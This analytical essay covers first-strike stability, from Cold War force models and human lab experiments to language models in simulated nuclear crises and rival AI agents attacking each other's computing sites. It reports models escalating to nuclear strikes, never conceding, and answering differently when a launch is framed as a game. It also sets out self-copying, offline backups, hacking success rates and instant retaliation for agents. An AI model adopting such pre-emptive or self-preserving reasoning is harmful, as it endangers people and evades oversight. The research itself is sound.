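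The score was badly designed for measuring first-strike stability because it combined everything into one ratio of national power and left out what would survive an attack. Two countries would each score 100 whether both were in posture A or both were in posture B. A weak harvest or a slowing economy could lower the Soviet score without making Soviet submarines any easier to find. The emphasis on the Second World War probably reflects the memory of the German surprise attack in 1941.

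The other half of RYAN was a search for signs that the West was preparing to attack. The KGB told its officers abroad what to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, who worked in its London station while spying for Britain, later said that the officers reported alarming signs they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. So the programme could raise the estimated chance of attack, q, at the same time as the model's results suggested that the Soviet Union was too weak to deter one.

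In November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The 1990 review concluded that the Soviet fear was probably genuine and that American intelligence had been too quick to dismiss it. Historians still disagree about whether any top Soviet leader expected an attack. This is the case in which a crude force comparison seems most likely to have contributed to fear.

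### Desperation and dangerous ideas

After a briefing comparing American and Soviet missiles and bombers, Rusk told his colleagues to concentrate on the factors that make people "pull the nuclear trigger", according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Davis tried to do roughly this in his 1989 RAND study. He wrote nine short scenarios in which somebody launches a first strike, compared them with research on how people make bad decisions, and looked for the reasoning the scenarios had in common.

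Calculated advantage played a small part in the scenarios Davis found. Most involved desperation and fatalism, and he thought people in that state would feel compelled to act rather than see an incentive to. In one scenario, a submarine commander hears that his country is under attack, loses contact, and fires against procedure, though the attack was only a small demonstration. In another, a leader with no hope of winning strikes because he fears that failing communications will soon prevent retaliation.

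He grouped the beliefs that could lead to a strike, which he called "dangerous ideas":

- General nuclear war is inevitable and perhaps about to begin, for instance because the enemy is irrational or somebody has lost control of some weapons.
- The enemy is almost certain to strike first.
- Going second would be much worse than going first, because a first strike might disarm the enemy, paralyse its leaders or force it to surrender.

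Leaders might also hold a fourth belief, that the enemy's reply to a first strike would be limited. Kaysen's plan relied on the fourth belief, and Power's advice to Kennedy started from the first. In the threshold model, the first two beliefs raise q, and only the third concerns C1 and C2. Force calculations therefore address one of the main routes to a first strike, and Davis thought analysts usually gave these calculations too much prominence.

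His scenarios are hypotheses that can't show how often leaders would reason this way, and he called the study "essentially a think piece". But the story of the submarine resembles a real event. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, its commander thought that war had begun and ordered his officers to prepare the torpedo, which no one would have predicted from an estimate of surviving missiles.

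Davis also gave reasons for optimism. Political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, usually seek a range of advice, and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. Kennedy's behaviour fits this description. But Davis warned that the same leaders might reason differently under extreme stress, or might have handed some decisions to commanders who saw their job as hitting targets.

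Davis still wanted to use force calculations to compare postures. Kent was one of the study's reviewers, and the two men agreed on more than the criticism suggests. Davis also wanted governments to get rid of vulnerable forces so that the third dangerous idea would at least be false, because no amount of education would make the idea go away if going first really could disarm the enemy. He opposed targeting plans with goals that only a first strike could achieve, such as killing the enemy's leaders before they could respond, because in a crisis such goals could become a reason to pre-empt.

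Calculation can also correct a misleading impression that leaders get from military charts. Davis described a typical chart on which a first strike destroys far more of one class of enemy targets than a second strike does, which makes going second look much worse. A chart of deaths in the leader's own country might show a catastrophe in both cases. When C1 and C2 are nearly equal, the strike threshold is close to 100 percent. Davis likewise concluded that going first would make sense only for a leader who was absolutely certain that an attack was coming.

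He recommended showing leaders the best and worst cases along with the expected one, and reminding them of past blunders by people who had felt certain. The models he built for this purpose followed written rules about how leaders might reason. He wanted staffs to use them in studies and war games well before a crisis, but never to make the decision itself.

### Does the nuclear balance affect decisions?

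Scholars have argued for decades about whether the ratio of nuclear forces matters. Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser hold, with some differences, that it hardly matters once a country can destroy several enemy cities after being attacked. They argue that a disarming strike is very difficult, a retaliatory force is comparatively easy to keep, and no political gain is worth losing those cities.

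The Kargil war of 1999 gives this view some support. Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and India was fighting to push them back. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons only a year earlier, and neither could have been very sure what the other's arsenal contained. When India's army chief said that he might need to open a second front, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee was shocked and pointed out that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. India kept its forces on its own side of the line, even though it suffered more casualties as a result, and the existence of some Pakistani weapons seems to have been enough to restrain it.

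Matthew Kroenig reads Kargil differently. He finds that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to get its way in a crisis, and he counts Kargil as an example. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that nuclear weapons do little to help a country succeed when it threatens another to make it give something up. India's conventional strength is a simpler explanation for Kargil, because Pakistan was close to defeat on the ground when it withdrew. Countries with larger nuclear arsenals also often have larger economies and armies, and they can choose which crises to enter, so the effect of the arsenal is hard to isolate.

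The results also depend on which crises a researcher counts. When Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other at Doklam in 2017, almost nobody expected nuclear use, so the nuclear balance could hardly affect the outcome. A sample full of such cases will show that the balance has a small effect, but it is weak evidence about a crisis in which one side doubts that its weapons would survive.

Interviews with Soviet officers support parts of both positions. In the early 1990s, John Hines and colleagues questioned senior officers and officials for a Pentagon study and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. General Andrian Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and reduce the armed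 forces to a thousandth of their strength. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev was trembling and asked the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise.

But the same officers had taken the threat to their forces seriously. Brendan Green and Austin Long, who used these interviews and other Soviet-bloc sources, argue that Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s were not confident that their retaliation was secure. They worried about accurate American missiles, the vulnerability of their submarines and attacks on their command system, and they spent heavily on mobile missiles and protected communications. The interviews have weaknesses, since the officers were speaking from memory, to Americans, after their side had lost. Still, the spending is hard to explain if everyone believed that a few surviving weapons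 were enough and that those weapons were safe.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from mixing two kinds of decision. When Kennedy and Brezhnev had to imagine giving the order, they reacted to the absolute number of deaths, with little sign that they cared about ratios. Planners deciding what to build over the next ten years paid close attention to what would survive. If that is right, the index is better suited to planning decisions, and C1 itself is the better measure for predicting whether a leader would give the order. In the 1963 study the American C1 was 63 million deaths, and Kennedy did not find that acceptable even though C2 was 93 million.

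## What people and language models do in first-strike experiments

There have been only a handful of nuclear crises, and nobody can rerun one with a different C1 or C2. In an experiment, researchers can change these costs one at a time and observe how players respond. The players have far less to lose than a government, so their behaviour is better evidence of how fear affects the decision to attack than of how often leaders would attack.

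In *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), players could launch a "sudden death" surprise attack or ask to inspect each other's weapons. Later experiments isolate fear as a motive better, because a player gains nothing by attacking unless the other player is about to attack.

### Striking out of fear alone

Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* has the simplest design. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with a red button on the screen. If neither presses the button before time runs out, both keep all their money. If one presses, that player pays a small fee, and the other loses much more and can no longer press.

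Simunovic and two colleagues first published results in 2013. Each player started with 1,500 yen. Pressing the button cost 100 yen, and the victim lost 1,000. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated the game with 176 Japanese students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). These students started with 1,000 yen (about $9) and could lose only 500.

| Experiment | Players | C1/C2 | Threshold if both may press | Share who pressed |
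|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 32 | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 2013, second study | 132 | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 2017 | 176 | 20% | 33% | 19% |

Like Schelling's version of the threshold, the fourth column allows for both players attacking, here with each equally likely to be faster.

As the threshold logic predicts, fewer people pressed when an attack would cost them less. But the logic does not predict who pressed. At least half of the people in 2013 did not press, although enough others did to make pressing the better choice, and 34 people pressed in 2017, when the rate was too low to justify it. The comparison between years is also rough, because the pressing rates in the two 2013 studies differed by 20 percentage points with the same payoffs.

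The first study included a version in which only one of the two players could press. Just one of 26 did so. A player in that position has nothing to fear, so the result suggests that few people attack out of spite. Schelling's rational players would all hold back if they knew that the outside chance of an attack was only 4 percent. Instead, half the players pressed when both could, which is the kind of compounding that he expected from people who don't calculate. (With a sample of 26, though, the true rate of spite could be as high as about 20 percent.)

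The 2017 questionnaire also supports this. Only five of the 176 students said a successful attack would satisfy them more than mutual restraint. The students who pressed also reported more worry that the other player would press first, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.7 for the rest. The students answered after learning how the game had ended, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

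Players became afraid even without a hostile opponent. The 2017 experiment sorted students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the students attacked members of their own group and the other group equally often. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found the most attacks when a group of three faced one person. They suggest that the groups attacked because they wrongly expected a lone opponent to attack out of fear.

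### Arms races in the laboratory

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a game with many rounds, in any of which a player could "deactivate" the other. The deactivated player lost all past earnings and most future ones and could not strike back. Players strongly feared attacks made out of pure nastiness, though Abbink and de Haan found none. Up to 80 percent of players struck in some conditions, but trust between players could greatly reduce attacks.

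In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let players buy weapons. They paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. A strike cost A$1.50 and destroyed the player with fewer rockets, even if that player was the attacker. If both had the same number, it destroyed both. A destroyed player lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 percent of later ones. Players earned A$31.50 on average.

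| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets visible | 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| Half-rocket lead, with trade | 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

Players who cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did too, would never strike or buy a rocket. The threshold model predicts behavior better. If a player gets ahead in the second round and lotteries pay about A$2.50 each, the other player's strike would cost about A$27, so C1/C2 is only about 6 percent. Peace also costs money, because staying safely ahead means buying more rockets, and two rockets cost more than one strike. In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately.

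When the rockets are hidden, a player who thinks there is an even chance that the other has at least as many risks losing everything by striking. That raises the expected cost of striking from A$1.50 to about A$15 and the threshold to about 55 percent. All three strikes in this version destroyed both players, and one of the players who struck later called it a mistake. Sixteen other pairs had unequal arsenals without knowing it and stayed at peace. This supports the finding by Kent's team that hidden weapons can be stabilizing, although players in the experiment could not spy on each other or mistake a rival's secrecy for preparation for war.

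Strikes were less common when one player had a clear lead than when the lead was narrow. In games where one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes happened while the gap was still half a rocket, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. With a gap that large, the weaker player could not catch up in a single round, so the stronger player had time to wait.

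When trade was allowed, each pair could divide A$7 per round, and they nearly always split it equally. An equal split was worth about A$1 more per round to each player than a lottery, so an early strike gave up about A$11 in future gains on top of its price. Strikes fell sharply, as they should when C1 is higher.

Fear explains most, but not all, of the behaviour. In the version with visible rockets, three of the 58 players (about 5 percent) struck in the final round, when there was nothing left to protect. A similar share seemed to act from spite in the button game.

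The experiment's rules make a strike between equals suicidal, which guarantees its other apparent finding, that equal arsenals keep the peace. In posture B the two countries also have equal forces, but each would still lose much less by striking first.

In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang also tested the related problem of a rival that is growing stronger. A declining power had to accept the rising power's offer or fight before the odds shifted against it. Players fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself to later terms. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. These results fit Powell's argument that rapid shifts in power make deals hard to keep.

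### Experienced players in a war game

Students playing for small sums may not behave like officials. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two war games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised an invented country, Green, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening an ally. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. Both knew that Purple had military AI, but only one knew how capable it was.

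The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in their overall strategy, how much pressure they applied at first, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But players who didn't know Purple's capability seemed to probe differently, choosing mid-range signals for 60 percent of their opening moves, compared with 36 percent in the informed group. After Purple launched large conventional strikes in the third round, the uninformed players also chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. They preferred to hit Purple's weapons, whereas the informed players preferred to disrupt Purple's decision-making and slow the crisis down.

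The games are too small to support CSIS's reading of this result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With 29 players, a real difference could easily go undetected, and one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance. CSIS had also scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green did, so no player could set off or prevent a spiral of fear. Purple attacked first, both countries had secure retaliatory forces, and the AI never made a decision at machine speed. The games therefore tested how people respond to an attack by a rival with unfamiliar AI, rather than whether they would strike first.

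### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies of language models as players, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

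In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran a longer nuclear simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other or copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" raised a nuclear-level choice by one to three steps, and only the side whose choice was changed knew about the accident.

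| Model | Games reaching a limited nuclear strike or higher | Games reaching a nuclear threat to cities or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times when an accident escalated its choice of a slightly less severe action. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when losing badly.

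The experiment's design probably inflates these alarming rates. The first column counts any choice at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two higher steps that are threats. Models also had many chances to choose one of these steps. Games averaged about 16 turns, and over that many turns a 10 percent chance of nuclear use per turn would produce it in about 81 percent of games. Most importantly, the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The victory conditions ignored civilian deaths. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling, but under those rules a concession mostly meant losing territory.

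### The first-strike scenario

One of Payne's scenarios deals directly with pre-emption. He told the language models that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that hesitation meant annihilation. This makes C1 low, C2 enormous and the chance of attack high, so under the threshold model a language model should strike unless it treats the briefing as unreliable.

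Gemini ordered all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2. Its stated reason was that "the window for preemptive action is closing". In its game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it feared. Gemini then eased off, and Claude gradually escalated and won. In early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated despite the briefing. With a deadline, it escalated to a final nuclear warning, and an accident then turned this into all-out war.

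The rules did not match the briefing's claim that going first is an advantage. Even an all-out exchange destroyed only about 18 percent of a side's nuclear forces in a turn, before adjusting for relative strength, so neither side could disarm the other with one strike. The scenario therefore tests how models respond when told that going first is an advantage. It can't show whether they would judge this correctly from the forces themselves.

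Payne also reports a modest advantage for the side assigned to be the aggressor, which won 10 of 18 games between different models. If both sides were equally likely to win each game, the aggressor would still win at least 10 of 18 about 41 percent of the time.

### Deadlines and prompts

Deadlines had the clearest effect. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 percent of its games without a deadline, and it lost every one of those games against another model. When there was a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent of its games. In one contest, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would get all of the disputed mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a nuclear strike. It acknowledged the danger of nuclear use but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

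The threshold model can account for this, because a deadline makes peace worse for the losing side. But the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, including the survival of the government, and Payne says he can't fully separate the two effects. He suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training on human feedback, which may set a high bar for escalation without forbidding it, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that from the games.

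Models were much less likely to choose nuclear weapons when they faced one decision at a time. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in which the country making the decision was a real nuclear-armed state. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

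The models' answers depended on details of the question. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models picked them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Even when only the order of the options differed between prompts, all five runs of a model agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do in a crisis.

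*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest over an invented resource in which only one country has nuclear weapons. Launching them wins the game, and the other side cannot retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

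It is hard to tell how much newer models differ from older ones, because the 2024 and 2026 studies used different games as well as different models. The best clue is an earlier study by Payne and a colleague, in which models made about 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model played ruthlessly, OpenAI's cooperated even when this lowered its score, and Anthropic's adapted to its opponent. Payne sees similar styles in the nuclear games, which used later models. But GPT-5.2's change under a deadline shows that a model's style in one setting may not carry over to another.

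### Comparing people with models

The students had real money at stake, though only a few dollars in the button game. A language model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed, and its goal comes from the prompt or from training. If the rules reward territory, its use of nuclear weapons may reflect an attempt to win the game rather than a willingness to accept a nuclear war.

Models have also learned from a large amount of writing about the Cold War, and Payne based his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962, so some of the models' strategic reasoning may be imitation. Payne replies that models given the same briefing behaved very differently and kept their styles when they switched sides. The briefing alone therefore did not determine their choices, but different models could still be imitating different parts of the same literature. A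 model's stated reasons also may not explain its choice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Models have refused to answer a direct question about a launch but played through the same decision as a game, which suggests that they treat the two situations differently. A military user might present a real decision as either a direct question or a game.

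The human samples are narrow too. In the 2017 button game, 30 percent of men pressed but only 5 percent of women, a gap that was not clear in the 2013 studies. But a sample of 176 students contains 176 separate people, while the roughly 380,000 answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues come from eight models. Those answers can give a precise description of the eight models, but they are much weaker evidence about a new one.

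The clearest difference so far between people and language models is in their willingness to back down. More than 60 percent of CSIS's players combined several kinds of pressure in their opening response, and both groups looked for diplomatic ways out. In a real crisis, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Payne's models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never offered even a symbolic concession. In Powell's games, the option to submit keeps a frightened government from striking, so a player that never uses it removes an important safeguard. The scoring rule in Payne's simulation may explain why the models never conceded, and a version that penalized both sides for the destruction would help test this.

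The experiments with people also have a control that the model simulations lack. Researchers took away one player's button and found that most attacks came from fear. The closest equivalent for models is the game with one nuclear power, but a strike in that game wins the prize, so it measures temptation rather than fear. To separate fear from temptation, researchers could give models the button game, in which striking gains nothing, and vary how much each side loses in each outcome and whether the other side can strike.

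## Setting the model's parameters for AI agents

The language models in those experiments played nuclear-armed governments. An analyst could also apply the method to a conflict in which the forces are AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. Suppose two rival agents run equal numbers of copies of the same software, spread over many computing sites, and each can attack the other's sites over a network. A first strike would mean disabling most of the rival's copies before they could respond.

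Most published work addresses a different question: whether governments would attack one another's AI projects. The translation of the nuclear variables below and the calculations that use it are original illustrations. The test results and the models credited to named authors come from published work.

### The chance of disabling a site

The kill probability, p, is the variable with the most recent evidence. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2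 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

Twelve successes in a row don't show that p is 1, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would manage the same run about 5 percent of the time. All the attempts were also against one network, so they show that the model can repeat an attack but not that it would succeed against 12 separate networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on a wider range of targets, in which the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

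The conditions at Zero Energy favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that its safeguards were off. Breaking into a company network also differs from disabling a data centre or destroying every copy of a program that runs there. Any value of p for a defended computing site is still close to a guess.

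Any estimate of p will also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in 10, and also succeeded against a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. By December two models were succeeding against a much harder network every time.

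### Translating the other variables

There is less evidence about the other parameters. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human pace. The number is an illustration of what copying could do, not a count. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes computing power as relatively easy to sabotage and, at present, very centralised, which suggests many copies per site.

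| Nuclear model | AI agents | What is known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Running copies | No fixed number, since it depends on available hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues use 10,000 as an illustration |
| Silos | Computing sites | Few and large, if Delaney is right about centralisation |
| Warheads per missile | Copies per site | Probably high, for the same reason |
| Kill probability (p) | Chance that an attack disables a site | 23 of 23 completed runs against one test network with no active defenders, and 86 of 226 in Irregular's tests. Unknown for defended sites |
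| Warheads used per attack | Time and money per attack | Medians of 15.4 hours and $168, or 42.6 hours and $429, in Constantin's account |
| Rebuilding time | Time for the number of copies to double | Ten minutes assumed below. Free hardware sets the limit |
| Warning time | Time to detect an attack and respond | Assumed below |
| Value | Whatever the agent's goals make it want to keep | Unknown, and may change with its instructions |
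| Damage preference (λ) | Weight on harming the rival | Unknown, and could be zero or negative |

Posture A was stable in the worked case because an attacker had to use up 1,000 warheads to destroy 800. A copy of an AI agent isn't used up when it disables one site and can go on to attack another, which undermines the main lesson of that case.

Suppose each agent has 1,500 copies, of which 500 are hidden and 1,000 are at sites the rival can find. With p at 0.8, two attempts on each site leave the victim with 540 copies, while the attacker still has all 1,500. Using the worked case's damage curve and a λ of 0.3, C1 is 0.48, C2 is 0.95 and the index is 0.26. The result is the same whether each site holds one copy or ten. Spreading the copies out only makes the attacker do ten times as much work, and at $168 an attempt, two attempts on each of 1,000 sites would cost $336,000. (That assumes the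 sites are no harder to break into than Zero Energy.)

When an attacker can keep trying, the index depends on why attempts fail. A success rate of 38 percent could mean that each attempt has a 38 percent chance of success at every site. Nine attempts on each site would then disable almost 99 percent of the sites, and the index would be 0.24. The same rate could also mean that attempts always succeed at 38 percent of sites and never at the rest. In that case, 620 of the 1,000 copies at known sites would survive any number of attempts, and the index would be 0.72. Irregular's overall score is consistent with both cases, so an analyst would need results from repeated attempts on each target to tell which applies.

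### Shared flaws

Suppose an attack on 1,000 copies destroys each one with probability 0.9. If the copies survive or fail independently, about 100 survive, and the chance that none survives is $0.9^{1000}$, or about 2 in $10^{46}$.

Copies of one program have the same weaknesses, however, so independence is a poor assumption. If f is the chance that the attacker has found a single flaw that disables all of them, the chance of total loss is

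$$f + (1-f) \times 0.9^{1000}$$

With f at 5 percent, the chance of total loss is at least 5 percent, though the average number of survivors falls only from 100 to 95. Running 10,000 copies instead of 1,000 wouldn't reduce that chance.

Copies of a program can share a flaw, as can missiles of one type. But the copies can be exactly identical, while the missiles differ in age, wear and maintenance.

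Using programs with different designs lowers the chance of losing them all to design flaws. If two designs each have a 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance of losing both that way is 0.25 percent. But if there is also a 1 percent chance of a flaw in something both rely on, such as their chips or operating system, the total is about 1.25 percent. An agent might also avoid this remedy because a program with a different design may have different goals, a problem a country doesn't face when it adds bombers to its missiles.

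Shared flaws are most dangerous when each agent has found one in the other. If each could destroy all of the other's copies, including hidden ones, C1 would be 0.07 and C2 would be 1.08. Each agent would do better by striking if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 6 percent, compared with 51 percent in the earlier example. Neither could easily tell whether the other had found a flaw.

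### Regrowth

An AI agent cut from 1,000 copies to 10 would need 6.6 doublings to return to full strength, according to the doubling formula for forces that can rebuild. If the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, that takes about 66 minutes.

The surviving copies can multiply only if free hardware exists. If the attack also disables 90 percent of the machines, the 10 surviving copies grow to 100 after 33 minutes and then stop because no machines are free. Machines are therefore better than copies both as the unit to count and as the target to attack.

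In the example with an index of 0.26, the victim could grow back from 540 copies to 1,500 in about 15 minutes if its machines still worked, so the attacker would have gained very little in a conflict that lasted for days. C1 and C2 would both be close to 0.84, and the index would be close to 1. If the machines were destroyed along with the copies, the index would stay at 0.26.

Fast regrowth also makes a slow attack pointless. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took long enough for 92 doublings, so an attacker that took the sites one by one would keep falling further behind. It would have to prepare its attacks in advance and finish them at almost the same time. A rival that noticed the preparations would have good reason to expect an attack.

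Copying creates a first-move advantage even if nobody attacks. If two equal agents can double their number of copies every ten minutes and one starts an hour earlier, it will have 64 times as many copies as the other until it runs out of hardware. An hour's head start would make almost no difference in a race to rebuild nuclear weapons.

A copy in offline storage is a little like a submarine at sea, because an attack over a network can't reach it. It protects against total loss, but it can't retaliate until somebody loads it onto a working machine. It therefore deters an attack only if the rival believes somebody will.

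### Reaction time

An agent that could retaliate with its whole force before an attack landed would have the equivalent of perfect launch on warning, which raises its rival's C1 to C2. Software might come much closer to this than a missile crew, because it can check for signs of attack many times a second and respond at once.

But frequent checking multiplies even very rare errors. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 times a second and each check has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the expected number of false alarms per year is

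$$1{,}000 \times 31{,}600{,}000 \times 10^{-9} \approx 32$$

That is one false alarm every 11 or 12 days. If two agents watch each other this way, an error by either can start a war, and together they produce about 63 false alarms a year. To produce only one per century, a single agent would need an error rate of about one in three trillion.

Requiring a second detector to agree would greatly reduce mistaken attacks if the two detectors' errors were independent. But if one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that triggers both detectors, the agent would still attack by mistake about once every three years.

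In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage calls this kind of conflict a "flash war", after the 2010 stock market "flash crash". In a flash war, automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before people can work out what is happening. Brundage doubts that hotlines would be fast enough unless governments prepared them for this purpose.

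People have sometimes had just enough time to correct a warning system's mistake. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Minnesota during the Cuban missile crisis. Alarms then spread to other bases, and the one at a base in Wisconsin signalled the start of a war. An officer there realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. If an AI agent retaliated within a millisecond, nobody would have time to catch such a mistake.

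Regrowth could make such speed unnecessary. An agent that can restore its copies within an hour loses little by spending an hour confirming that an attack is real, provided its hardware would survive.

### What an agent values

Nobody has a list like Kent's of what an AI agent would least want to lose. An agent built to finish a task might lose nothing when its copies are destroyed, as long as some other system finishes the work. An agent that wanted only to continue in some form would lose almost nothing until its last copy was destroyed. The same attack would therefore have a different damage curve for each agent.

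λ is just as uncertain. The table shows its effect in the example with an index of 0.26, with the cost of peace set at λ.

| λ | How the agent regards damage to its rival | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | As a gain | 28% |
| 0 | With indifference | 54% |
| −0.3 | As a loss | 72% |

An agent that cared about its rival's losses would therefore tolerate much more fear before it struck. But λ, the weight an agent puts on harming its rival, may not be stable. In the nuclear simulations, the language models' behaviour changed with deadlines and prompts, so λ could change with an agent's instructions.

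### Forces that nobody can count

Satellite searches disproved the missile gap, but there is no equivalent search for a program, which can run on any suitable machine and may double its number of copies during a count.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a harder version of this problem, in which an agent can never be sure that it knows about every other agent nearby. Its main example is the idea that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects, but it also mentions open networks of autonomous agents. In the model, an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible has located one other agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither.

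Suppose one course would be best if no unseen agent did anything. Dam proves that it remains best, whatever else the agent believes, only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is no more than

$$\frac{m}{m + a(n-1)}$$

Here m is the extra survival time expected from the course if no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of surviving a period in which nobody attacks, and n is the number of periods after the first. In Dam's example, the located agent is certain to attack in every later period. Over two later periods, striking it gives an expected survival of 2.63 periods, compared with 1.91 for doing neither, so m is 0.72. With a at 0.9, the limit is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 44.5 percent. Over 200 later periods, the limit falls to 3.9 percent.

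Above the limit, striking may still be the right choice, but the case for it depends on a guess about the unseen agents. Another course might be better, for instance, if a bystander would help an agent that held back and attack one that struck first. Kent's method does not account for such bystanders, and Dam found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the question also assumed a known set of players.

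### Attack tools that work only once

The drawdown calculation assumes that the hundredth warhead works as well as the first. But a cyberattack often depends on a flaw the victim doesn't know about, and using the flaw may reveal it. If the victim can fix the flaw at all its sites within minutes, only the first wave of the attack works.

*Timing of Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use a cyber tool, based on two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that the tool will still work in the next period if it is used now, and persistence is the chance that it will still work if it isn't. High persistence favours waiting until the stakes are high, while high stealth favours using the tool sooner.

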